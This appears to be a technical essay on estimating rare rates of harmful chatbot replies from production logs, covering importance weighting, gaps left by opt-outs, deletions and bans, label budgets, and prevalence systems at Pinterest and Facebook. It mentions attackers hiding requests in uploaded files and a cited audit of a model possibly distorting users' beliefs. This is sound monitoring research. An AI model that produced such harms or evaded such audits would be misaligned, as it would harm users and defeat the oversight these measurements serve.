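The correction is safest when applied to labelling. Dobi and colleagues sample risky and widely seen content more often, then divide by the probabilities they set. User complaints cannot replace this sampling, because nobody knows how likely a given harm is to lead to a complaint. Dobi and colleagues note that some users do not report content they seek, and at Pinterest prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions and gets them has no reason to complain.

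The probability of the model's reply is like the probabilities Netflix recorded, because the model sampled its reply from known probabilities. A developer who has kept the old model and its settings can calculate the probability of any logged reply, but an outside researcher usually can't.

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, explain why the prompt mix is harder to correct for. They multiply a ratio for the change of population by a ratio for the change of policy. In a randomised trial the policy ratio is exact, because the experimenters set the old policy's probabilities. The population ratio must still be estimated from data, because randomising who gets a drug doesn't make the trial's patients resemble the patients who will take it later. Kato and colleagues estimate this ratio by comparing a sample from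 each population, and the sample from the new population needs no outcomes. An analyst studying a chatbot therefore needs some prompts from the traffic of interest but doesn't need replies to them.

Their doubly robust version predicts outcomes for the second sample. With enough data, it is accurate if either the outcome model or the product of the two ratios is correct.

Both ratios assume that the outcome for a given context and action follows the same distribution throughout. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) makes this assumption too, and likewise separates a shift in contexts from a shift in policy. For a harm rate, the judge must treat a given reply to a given prompt the same way in both bodies of traffic. If the company tightens its content policy in between, none of the three parts will correct for it. Williams and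 colleagues deal with this by fixing the instructions to their automated judges before they make a forecast and reusing them after release.

### Two real corrections to a chat log

The prompt-mix part of the correction is easy to work out when the company itself has sampled the log. OpenAI's usage statistics are based on 100,000 messages a month, drawn from an internal table that is already a sample. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the sampling rate of that table varies over time. The guide that OpenAI supplies with the data files describes how it corrects for this by giving each message a weight for its day, so that each day's share of the monthly sample matches its true share of that month's messages. The weights never exceed 1.5 and have only a minor effect.

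The choice between sampling messages and sampling conversations can lead to a larger correction. According to OpenAI's methodology page, *How People Use ChatGPT* took a uniform sample of conversations and picked one random message from each, while the newer statistics come from sampling messages directly, which changes some of the reported shares. Under the older design, a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation.

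Sampling one reply per conversation underestimates the rate of harmful replies if long conversations go wrong more often. Suppose a log has 900 conversations with two replies each, none harmful, and 100 conversations with twenty replies each, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The 3,800 replies then contain two harmful ones on average, a rate of 53 per 100,000. An analyst who samples one reply per conversation takes only a tenth of the sample from long conversations and finds an average rate of 10 per 100,000. Weighting each sampled reply by the number of replies in its conversation brings the estimate back to 53. This is inverse propensity weighting, and the propensities are known exactly because the analyst chose the replies at random and can count how many each conversation has.

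Nobody has such exact numbers for a change in what users ask. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes in the prompt mix could explain this, but so could updates to OpenAI's instructions to the model, so we can't tell from the variation how much the prompt mix changed.

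### What the log leaves out

Real logs have gaps that are not random, unlike the thinning considered so far. Williams and colleagues exclude users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. They also drop conversations with file attachments, which their software cannot yet process, and study only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. They call their estimates "most representative of this filtered slice of production traffic".

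Some of this missing traffic is very different from the rest. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64% of the text that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, as of June 2026. A coding agent can run commands and edit files, so it can leak data or damage a system, which a chatbot that only writes text cannot do directly. A log of consumer chats is therefore a poor guide to such harms, however large it is. Leaving out attachments also matters because an attacker can put the dangerous part of a request in an uploaded file.

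Users also exclude their own conversations from the sample. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out of training applies to all of a user's new conversations. Someone who has not opted out can still exclude a single conversation by selecting a temporary chat before typing anything.

Conversations can also go missing from a log after the model has replied. OpenAI's usage statistics leave out deleted conversations, and users decide what to delete after reading the replies. Suppose they delete 5% of harmless conversations but half of the harmful ones, and each conversation has one reply. The running example's log would then contain 0.6 harmful replies per 100,000 instead of 1.2. Weights based on the prompt cannot correct this, because when two people send the same prompt, the one who gets a harmful reply may be the only one to delete the conversation.

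The same statistics exclude accounts that OpenAI has banned. This is sensible in a study of how people use ChatGPT, but it could badly distort a harm rate. If banned accounts had sent 80% of the attacks in the running example, removing their messages would lower the measured rate to 0.4 per 100,000, a third of the true figure, even though those users had already received harmful replies. Excluding them is easier to defend when estimating next month's rate, although a banned user can open a new account.

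Bans are common enough for this to matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported banning 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). An analyst cannot work out the size of the correction from this figure, because it does not include how many messages those accounts had sent or how many of the replies were harmful.

Filters can also make a log understate how often the model produces harmful replies. Suppose a separate program blocks 90% of the harmful replies to attacks, and the log keeps only what users received. The log will correctly show that users received 0.3 harmful replies per 100,000, but the model produced 1.2. A developer who plans to use the model in another product, without the filter, needs the second number, which that log does not contain.

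### Why weights cannot restore an absent group

Weighting can only give more weight to cases that are in the log. It can't correct for a group that is entirely absent, because that group fails the overlap condition.

The size of the resulting error depends on a rate that nobody has measured. Suppose a fifth of all traffic is absent and the harm rate in the other four-fifths is 1.2 per 100,000. The overall rate is

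0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × (rate in the absent traffic)

If the missing fifth of traffic is harmless, the overall rate is about 1.0 per 100,000. If it produces harmful outputs at ten times the rate of the logged traffic, the overall rate is 3.4 per 100,000. The log is equally consistent with both cases. Without any assumption about the missing traffic, the upper limit is about 20,000 per 100,000, which is too high to be useful.

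Opted-out users are a less obvious case, because the log may still contain people who resemble them. In the earlier example, attackers allowed the use of their data half as often as everyone else, and giving each logged attack double weight worked only because the logged attacks succeeded as often as the missing ones. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 40% of attackers allow the use of their data, and the attackers who refuse are more skilled, succeeding in 3 of 100 attempts instead of 1. The true harm rate is then 2.4 per 100,000, but the weighted estimate is still 1.2, even though the analyst knows both opt-in rates exactly.

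Skill is the hidden cause here, as membership of the niche item's audience was in the earlier example. An analyst can tell from the log whether it contains any attackers, but not whether they are as skilled as the attackers who opted out.

Labelling even a few chats from the missing traffic would help more than any reweighting of the rest, and this may be possible for some of it. The study's sample excludes temporary chats, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company can store them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If OpenAI labelled a random 1% of the stored chats before deleting them, each stored chat would have a known propensity of 0.01, and giving each labelled chat a weight of 100 would make the sample represent all the stored ones.

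## How much data does a rare rate need, and what does weighting do to the error?

Weighting by known propensities removes bias, but a sample can still contain too few harmful replies to give a usable estimate of the rate. The arithmetic is simplest for a random sample, in which every weight is 1.

### Counting without weights

Suppose a judge labels *n* replies drawn at random from traffic with harm rate *H*. The expected number of harmful replies is *nH*. The variance of the count is *nH*(1 − *H*), which is almost exactly *nH* when *H* is tiny, so its standard deviation is √(*nH*). Dividing by the expected count gives the relative error:

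relative error ≈ 1 / √(*nH*)

Precision therefore depends on the number of harms in the sample, however many harmless replies it contains. At the running example's rate of 1.2 per 100,000, a million labels yield 12 harms on average and an error of 29%. With 100,000 labels, the error is 91%. An error of 10% requires 100 expected harms, or 8.3 million labels. At 30 seconds per reply, one person would need about 35 working years to label them.

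Comparing two models also takes many labels. The successor in the running example has a rate of 1.6 per 100,000. A judge would have to label about seven million replies from each model for the expected gap between their rates to be twice its standard error. Even then, the measured gap would be less than twice its standard error about half the time.

When the count is small, the range of plausible rates extends further above the observed rate than below it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities. At 95% confidence, the lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. For 12 harms in a million replies, the observed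 rate is 1.2 per 100,000 and the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.1 per 100,000.

### When the sample contains no harm

A clean sample still limits how high the rate can be. The chance that *n* independent replies are all harmless is (1 − *H*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *H*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *H*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *H*, ln(1 − *H*) is nearly −*H*, which gives *H* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100,000 clean replies, the rate could still be 3 per 100,000, two and a half times the example's true rate. Ruling out a failure that happens once in ten million replies would take 30 million clean labels. These limits also assume that the judge catches every harmful reply. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

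Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can make some of these side effects look more frequent than they are. This happens because 3/*n* is an upper limit, which is high in any small trial regardless of the drug. Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count when they need a best guess for a category with no cases. For a sample of 100,000 with no cases, that would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000.

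Safety benchmarks are usually far too small for rates this low. Zero harmful replies on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public benchmark, are compatible with a rate of up to 0.57% on prompts of that kind, or 574 per 100,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run with no harmful replies should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that the rate is *p* and that it is half of *p*. Such a run of 100,000 prompts halves the odds in favour of the higher rate only if *p* is at least about 1.4 per 100,000. The rate in the running example is slightly below that. Kaur still sees a use for benchmarks, because at a rate of 1% the same halving takes only 138 prompts.

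### OpenAI's detection limit

Finding kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of is harder still, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues preregistered a calculation of how common a new kind would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic to find it. They assumed that the audit catches every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any kind more common than that calculated frequency.

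Splitting the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The limit is therefore the rate at which a kind has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That chance is almost exactly 0.5% when the expected count is 20. The sample held about 700,000 replies, so the limit is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

That is nearly seven times the limit of 0.43 per 100,000 that the 3/*n* rule gives for a single kind of harm the judge could already detect. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences. A new kind of harm at the running example's rate would occur 8.4 times in the sample on average and would reach ten only a third of the time.

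The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, but at three billion replies a day, a kind with a rate just below the limit would still occur about 86,000 times a day. The assumption that the audit never misses ten occurrences of a behaviour is largely untested. Williams and colleagues support it with one earlier behaviour that the audit would have caught, which they describe as relatively prevalent.

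### The variance of a weighted estimate

An analyst who cannot label millions of replies can oversample suspicious ones, which then have importance weights below 1. The estimated rate is (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *y*, where *w* is a reply's weight and *y* is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the general variance formula, which becomes simple for a harm rate. Each label contributes *w* · *y*, which averages *H*. The variance also requires the average of its square, *w*² · *y*. A case with weight *w* is 1/*w* times as common in the sample as in the traffic, so averaging *w*² · *y* over the sample gives the same result as averaging *w* · *y* over the traffic. That result is *H* · *w̄*, where *w̄* is the mean weight of the harmful cases, counting each as often as it occurs in the traffic. Subtracting *H*²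 and dividing by *nH*² gives

relative variance = (1/*n*) · (*w̄*/*H* − 1) ≈ *w̄* / (*nH*)

In a random sample *w̄* is 1, so the square root is the earlier 1/√(*nH*). Weighting reduces the error only if *w̄* is below 1, so the sample must contain more harmful cases than a random sample would. The weights of harmless cases do not appear in the formula. The ideal sample would consist entirely of harmful cases, each with weight *H*, and the estimate would have zero variance, but drawing that sample would require knowing in advance which replies were harmful.

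Suppose a judge labels a million replies, a third from each kind of prompt in the running example. The weights are 2.97 for everyday prompts, 0.03 for sensitive ones and 0.003 for attacks, and *w̄* is 0.25. The judge sees 333 times as many attacks as before, but the error only falls from 29% to 14%. Everyday prompts cause 8% of the harm but now account for 98% of the variance, because their weight is so large.

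Oversampling helps when the analyst can predict where the failures are. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated the error rates of classifiers by using the classifiers' own scores to choose which cases to label more often. On images of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, weighting cut the average squared error to less than a third of that from random labelling. On breast cancer data, with 50 labels, it did slightly worse than random labelling. Those classifiers were wrong 3.8% and 2.5% of the time, thousands of times more often than the example's chatbot does harm, so the tests are weak evidence about rates of a few per 100,000.

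### Why the usual effective sample size misleads

Analysts often summarise a weighted sample by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. The usual formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², ignores which cases are harmful. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the true effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated, and that the same weighted sample can suit one quantity and be "disastrous" for another.

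The table compares three samples of a million labelled replies. The third comes from a log in which attacks appear only a tenth as often as in the traffic, perhaps because attackers opt out, so each attack has a weight of 10.

| Sample | Usual effective sample size | Mean weight of harmful cases | Random labels with the same precision for the harm rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 29% |
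| A third from each kind of prompt | 341,000 | 0.25 | 4,000,000 | 14% |
| Attacks under-recorded tenfold | 992,000 | 8.5 | 118,000 | 84% |

By the usual formula, the third sample is nearly as good as a random one and the second is much worse. For estimating the harm rate, however, the second is the best of the three and the third is by far the worst. The under-recorded attacks barely affect the formula's result because there are only about a hundred of them among a million replies, but attacks cause most of the harm. An analyst can get a more relevant figure by dividing *n* by an estimate of *w̄*, though that estimate is reliable only if the sample contains harmful cases of every important kind.

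### Harms that the sample misses

A hypothetical team has a budget of 10,000 labels for the successor model. Attacks caused most of the old model's harm, so the team labels 9,000 attacks, 900 everyday prompts and 100 sensitive ones. The team does not know that most of the successor's harm comes from sensitive prompts.

The team finds about 45 harmful replies to attacks, each with a weight of 0.0011. It expects only 0.1 harmful replies to the sensitive prompts, so about nine times in ten it finds none. It then estimates a rate of about 0.50 per 100,000 with a standard error of 0.07, although the true rate is 1.6. In most of the remaining cases it finds one harmful reply to a sensitive prompt, which has a weight of 1 and adds 10 per 100,000 to the estimate. Because the method is unbiased, the estimates would average 1.6 over many repetitions, but the team runs the test only once.

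The true standard error is 4.6 per 100,000, about sixty times what the team would usually report. The reported figure is too small because the team calculates it from the harms it found, which all have tiny weights. A random sample of 10,000 replies would have had a slightly smaller true error, even though it would probably have contained no harms.

Engineers who simulate rare failures of physical systems know well that an estimate can settle too low while its measured error looks small. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses a case where this happens because the failure can occur in two ways and the sampling scheme targets only one. In an example from *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026), with four equally likely ways to fail, the estimate settles at a quarter of the true value.

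Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is not a reliable test of whether a weighted estimate has converged. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, however badly the sample matches the target. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, but they also give a practical example. They repeatedly simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and weighted the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, in order to estimate a quantity known to be exactly 1. Over a million repetitions, the estimated error stayed fairly small, which made the estimate look more accurate than it was.

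The 3/*n* rule offers some protection if the team applies it to each kind of prompt separately. With 100 clean sensitive prompts, the probability of harm could still be as high as 3%. Since these prompts are 1% of the traffic, they could contribute up to 30 harms per 100,000 replies. The 900 clean everyday prompts could contribute up to 330. The team's data are therefore compatible with a rate hundreds of times higher than 0.50 per 100,000, but the standard error does not reflect this.

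### How large a weighted sample has to be

Variance can also overstate the likely error. For the old model, if a third of the labels come from each kind of prompt and there are only 21,000 labels in total, the variance formula gives a relative error of 100%. But more than 99% of such samples contain no harmful reply to an everyday prompt, and their estimates centre on 1.1 per 100,000, give or take 0.2, which is close to the true 1.2. The large variance comes from the other 0.7% of samples, in which a single harmful reply to an everyday prompt adds 14 per 100,000 to the estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues against judging a method by such unlikely cases.

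Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore ask how large a sample must be for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability. For a rare event, their answer is roughly *e*^*L*, where *L* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution is from the distribution of the harmful cases themselves. For a harm rate,

*e*^*L* = (geometric mean of the harmful cases' weights) / *H*

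with the mean again taken over harmful cases as they occur in the traffic. In a random sample every weight is 1, so the threshold is 1/*H*, about 83,000 labels in the running example. With a third of the labels from each kind of prompt, it falls to about 540.

Neither figure is enough for a precise estimate. The theorem guarantees accuracy only for samples well above the threshold, and the necessary margin grows with the spread of the weights' logarithms. The team testing the successor, for example, has 10,000 labels, more than its threshold of about 8,600, but its estimate is usually less than a third of the true rate. The average does not reflect how widely the harmful cases' weights vary, from 0.001 to 11.

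Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with an exact condition. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to 1 if and only if *w*/(*nH*) shrinks to zero for practically all of the harm. In practice, *n* should be many times *w*/*H* for every kind of case that contributes much to the rate. For the team's sensitive prompts, *w* is 1, so *w*/*H* is about 62,500 and 10,000 labels are too few. Beh and colleagues also prove that a large expected number of harms in the sample is necessary but not always sufficient, which fits the team's experience with its expected 45 harms.

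To apply either result, an analyst must already know roughly where the harm is. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a check that needs only the weights. It passes if the largest weight is, on average, a small fraction of their sum, say below 1%. But they also give a counterexample in which half of the target's probability is on one point that the sample rarely includes. Until the sample includes that point, all the weights are equal and the check passes. The team's weights would pass too, since the largest is 11 and their sum is about 10,000.

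### Clipping large weights

Analysts often clip the weights, replacing every weight above a ceiling *c* with *c*, to stop one case from dominating the estimate. Clipping also introduces a bias, which for a harm rate can only be downward, because every harmful case adds to the estimate and clipping makes some of them add less. On average, a kind of case with weight *w* above the ceiling contributes only *c*/*w* of what it would without clipping. An identity in Beh and colleagues' proof shows that if the analyst instead discards the heavily weighted cases, the expected estimate loses exactly the share of harm that those cases cause.

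In the log that under-records attacks tenfold, each attack has a weight of 10. Clipping the weights at 5 halves the attacks' contribution and lowers the average estimate from 1.2 to 0.7 per 100,000. With a million labels, clipping still reduces the overall error, which combines bias and scatter, from 84% of the true rate to 60%. With ten million labels, the error is 27% without clipping and 44% with it, because most of the clipped error is now bias, which extra data cannot remove.

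A recommender team may accept such a bias if the clipped cases are obscure items that hardly affect the average. For a harm rate, the cases with the largest weights can account for most of the harm, as they do in this log. An analyst who clips should therefore report the estimate under several ceilings. If the estimate keeps rising with the ceiling, the clipped figure is too low. If it does not change, the sample may contain no heavily weighted harm, and the estimate could still be far too low.

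## How can a small labelling budget measure a rare harm?

Suppose a company has a complete log of its model's replies but can afford to label only a small part of it. It first runs a classifier that scores every reply by how likely it is to be harmful, then draws replies at random to label, giving high-scoring replies a greater chance of selection. To correct for this, it weights each labelled reply by the inverse of its chance of selection, which it knows because it set that chance. Hidden causes cannot bias this estimate, because only the random draw decides which replies get labels. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but leaves it unbiased, as long as every reply has some chance of selection.

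Williams and colleagues mention this kind of sampling for ChatGPT's traffic only as future work. The best-documented systems that use it measure harmful posts on social media.

### Ten million replies and 20,000 labels

The running example's log has ten million replies, 120 of them harmful. The company can afford 20,000 labels. It uses half of them on the 1% of replies with the highest scores, which include 108 of the harmful ones, and half on the rest.

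| | Top-scored 1% | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Harmful replies | 108 | 12 |
| Labels | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Replies that each label represents | 10 | 990 |
| Expected harms among the labels | 10.8 | 0.012 |
| Share of the estimate's variance | 8% | 92% |

If the company spread its labels uniformly, it would find 0.24 harms on average and have a relative error of 204%. The even split would find 45 times as many harms, but the error would only fall to 95%. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 12 harms that the classifier overlooked, because each one the company happened to label would count as 990 harms in the estimate.

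In about 99 samples out of 100, the labels from the rest of the log are all clean, and the estimate averages 1.08 per 100,000, give or take 0.33. That is close to the true rate of 1.2, but the company has no way of knowing it. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 clean labels are compatible with up to 2,970 harms in the rest, about 25 times the true total for the whole log.

Moving labels between the two groups helps only a little. The best split, about 4,600 labels for the top group and 15,400 for the rest, has an error of 84%, and finding it requires knowing both groups' harm rates in advance. A better classifier helps much more. If the top 1% held 99% of the harms instead of 90%, the even split would have an error of 41%.

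It is difficult to find out how good the classifier is. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the share of violations a platform catches depends on the total number of violations, which the platform has to estimate by sampling. In the example, the top group's 108 harms are 90% of the total if the rest contains 12, but only 3.5% if it contains 2,970, and the company's labels are consistent with both. A test set of known harms doesn't show which is right, because it contains only harms that somebody has already recognised.

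Skipping the low-scoring replies altogether can make the estimated rate too low. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. A small model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest. In a validation test, the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The others had no chance of being rated (a propensity of zero), so the published rates, such as 76 per 100,000 conversations for the most common severe problem, are probably somewhat low. Rating a random 1% of the rejected conversations as well would have removed this bias but made the estimate noisier.

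### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi and colleagues built a system to measure how many of Pinterest's views go to content that violates its policies. It has run daily for more than a year and uses a continuous score instead of two groups.

Each item that anyone viewed that day first gets a sampling weight:

*w* = *C*^ν · (*s*^γ + ε)

Here *C* is the item's number of views and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Items without a score get the day's median. The exponent ν controls how much views matter, and γ controls how strongly the score skews the sample. The small number ε keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero. In production both exponents are 1, so an item scoring 0.8 has about 80 times the sampling weight of an item with the same number of views that scores 0.01.

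An item's chance of selection on any one draw, *p*, is its sampling weight, *w*, divided by the sum of all the weights. To sample from tens of millions of items in a single pass, Pinterest picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(*U*)/*w*, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are more likely to be kept. This procedure never draws the same item twice, whereas the formulas below allow for repeats. Dobi and colleagues report that the two versions give similar estimates when the population is large.

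A language model then labels each sampled item by reading it against the written policy. The risk score plays no part in the label. With *Y* equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

Σ (*C* · *Y* / *p*) / Σ (*C* / *p*)

The numerator estimates the number of views that went to violations, and the denominator estimates the total number of views. This ratio is the self-normalised estimate from recommender research. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel out of *C*/*p*, which becomes proportional to 1/(*s* + ε). An item scoring 0.01 therefore counts about 80 times as much as one scoring 0.8, and this weighting exactly corrects for the oversampling of high-scoring items. In a chatbot's log each reply has one reader, so *C* is always 1 and only the score affects the weight.

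To get the 95% interval, the system computes *C* · (*Y* − estimated rate)/*p* for every draw. It calculates the standard error from the spread of these values, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A few heavily weighted violations can dominate a day's estimate, so the system also resamples the day's draws with replacement many times and flags days when the estimate depends on only a few items.

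For three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with a random sample of views. Precision improves by a smaller factor. By the variance formula for weighted estimates, a sixfold rise can reduce the error to 41% of its former size at best, and only if all the violations have the same weight. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, the share of violations rose from 0.5% to 1.9% and the interval narrowed by 46%, close to the maximum possible narrowing of about half.

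Raising γ to 4 made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, and wider than with no scores at all, because a few violations with low scores received very large weights. Of the settings tested, this one found the most violations and gave the least precise estimate, so the number of harms found was a poor basis for choosing between them.

In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the classifier much worse at telling violations from harmless items. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the intervals widened by 63%. The theory predicts both results when the evaluator sets the propensities.

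Pinterest's experience is a less clear guide to a harm rate of 1.2 per 100,000. The simulated rate was 0.48%, about 400 times higher, and the company keeps its real rates confidential. But it reports that 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day are enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. Together with the variance formula, those figures suggest that even the rarest of the three kinds of violation makes up at least about 45 views in 100,000.

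### Facebook's upper limits

Facebook has published results for rarer violations, which can occur in as few as 1 to 10 of every 100,000 items. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used roughly 1,000 labels per policy per day, and on many days the labelled items included no violations.

Bootstrapping, which redraws a sample from itself to see how much the estimate varies, fails on days when the labelled sample contains no violations. No redraw contains any either, so the interval shrinks to zero width when the uncertainty is greatest. Torabi and colleagues instead divided the classifier's scores into five to ten ranges. They started with a prior guess about the violation rate in each range, updated it with up to 30 days of labels, and averaged the rates, weighting each range by how much content it contained.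 For rare violations, Facebook then reported the upper end of the resulting interval.

In simulations with a true rate of 30 per 100,000, bootstrapped upper limits fell below that rate more than the intended 2.5% of the time. The new limits tended to be too high with few labels and were about right with 20,000 or more.

The method is much better for setting an upper limit on the number of harms than for estimating that number. Applied to the two groups in the running example, it would give a mean of 495 harms in the rest after 10,000 labels that found no harm, when the true number is 12. The estimate of 495 comes mostly from the prior because there is so little data.

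### Combining groups with weights

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro recommend stratified importance sampling for monitoring a classifier's mistakes. The evaluator divides the cases into groups and gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size. Within each group, the evaluator is more likely to select cases that look likely to be errors, and weights the labelled cases to correct for this. The overall estimate is the average of the groups' estimates, weighted by group size. Fixing the number of labels per group reduces chance variation in the estimate by preventing any group from being over-represented.

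Each figure in the table is the average squared error under random sampling divided by the method's average squared error, so a figure below 1 means the method did worse.

| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Groups only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.8% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
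| Proprietary | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination improves the breast cancer estimate, which weights alone did not. It does clearly worse on one digits dataset, and the gap in the last row is well within the margin of error. When labelling allows it, updating the sampling after a first batch can improve the estimate further. On MNIST with 100 labels, adaptive weighting reached 10.31.

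Evaluators of rare harms have to choose the groups carefully. If the groups in the running example were the top-scored 1% and the rest, proportional allocation would give the top group only 200 of the 20,000 labels, and with equal chances of selection within each group, the error would go back up to 204%. Grouping by something other than the score, such as the language of the conversation, avoids this problem. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro say that unequal allocation is better in theory but requires knowing how variable each group is, which nobody knows before labelling. Their lowest error rate, 0.44%, is still about 370 times the example's harm rate.

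### Adding the scores to the estimate

In all the designs so far except Facebook's, the classifier only decides which replies to label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use its scores in the estimate itself. Let *f* be the classifier's predicted probability that a reply is harmful, π the chance that the evaluator labels it, and *O* an indicator equal to 1 if the evaluator does. For a log of *N* replies, the estimated harm rate is

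(1/*N*) Σ [ *f* + *O* · (*y* − *f*) / π ]

This is the doubly robust estimator with known propensities, so it is unbiased however bad the classifier is. This holds only if the evaluator trains the classifier so that no reply's label influences the prediction for that reply. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which estimates totals from machine readings of administrative texts, meets this condition by making the prediction for each text with a model fitted to other texts.

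The variance depends on the squared mistakes, (*y* − *f*)², each divided by π. Zrnic and Candès show that it is best to label each reply with a probability proportional to the typical size of the mistake. If *f* is a correct probability and small, the typical mistake is about √*f*. A reply with a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful should then be labelled ten times as often as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, although it is a hundred times as likely to be harmful. On data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, their method needed fewer labels than a conventional estimate, in some cases by 80% or more.

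Adding the scores helps much less when the harm is rare. Even in the top-scored 1% of the running example, only about one reply in 930 is harmful, so a well-calibrated score there is around 0.001. When the evaluator finds a harmful reply, the score reduces the mistake only from 1 to 0.999. The scores would reduce the error noticeably only if the classifier gave most harmful replies a score near 1, but then so few replies would score that high that the company could label all of them.

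Confidently wrong scores do more damage, because a harmful reply scored near zero has almost no chance of selection and an enormous weight if selected. Zrnic and Candès limit this by mixing in uniform sampling, which by default gets half the labels when the classifier keeps learning during labelling. With 20,000 labels and ten million replies, assigning half the labels at random gives every reply at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so no harmful reply has a weight above 1,000.

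*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports a test on post-election survey data from the Pew Research Center in which a badly trained model made guided sampling less precise than uniform sampling. The paper's remedy is to mix the two, setting the mixture by an estimate of how large the model's mistakes are, with an allowance for error in that estimate. For rare harms, the estimate could be misleading. If the low-scoring replies in the data contain no harms, the classifier appears to make no serious mistakes there, and the method may shift labels away from those replies even though they cause most of the uncertainty.

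A simpler safeguard is to give every item a minimum chance of selection that the data cannot lower. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which measures patterns in toxic comments, uses a tenth of its labels for a pilot spread across all score levels. It collects the rest in four waves, refitting its model before each one and keeping a minimum chance of selection for every comment.

Pinterest also has a faster method that leaves out the correction. The company measures the violation rate in each range of scores once, on a labelled sample, and reuses those rates to produce thousands of estimates a day for its experiments (*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, 2026). This works if items with the same score are equally likely to break the policy in every experiment. If an experiment introduces violations that the classifier doesn't recognise, the estimate will miss them because nobody labels a sample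 from that experiment.

### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that the judge labels every reply correctly. Let *r* be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and *f* now be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

*M* = *r* · *H* + *f* · (1 − *H*)

For a rare harm, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose the judge catches every harmful reply and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a true harm rate of 1.2 per 100,000, the measured rate is 101 per 100,000, about 84 times too high. Misses matter less, because a judge that misses half of the harmful replies lowers the measured rate by at most 0.6 per 100,000.

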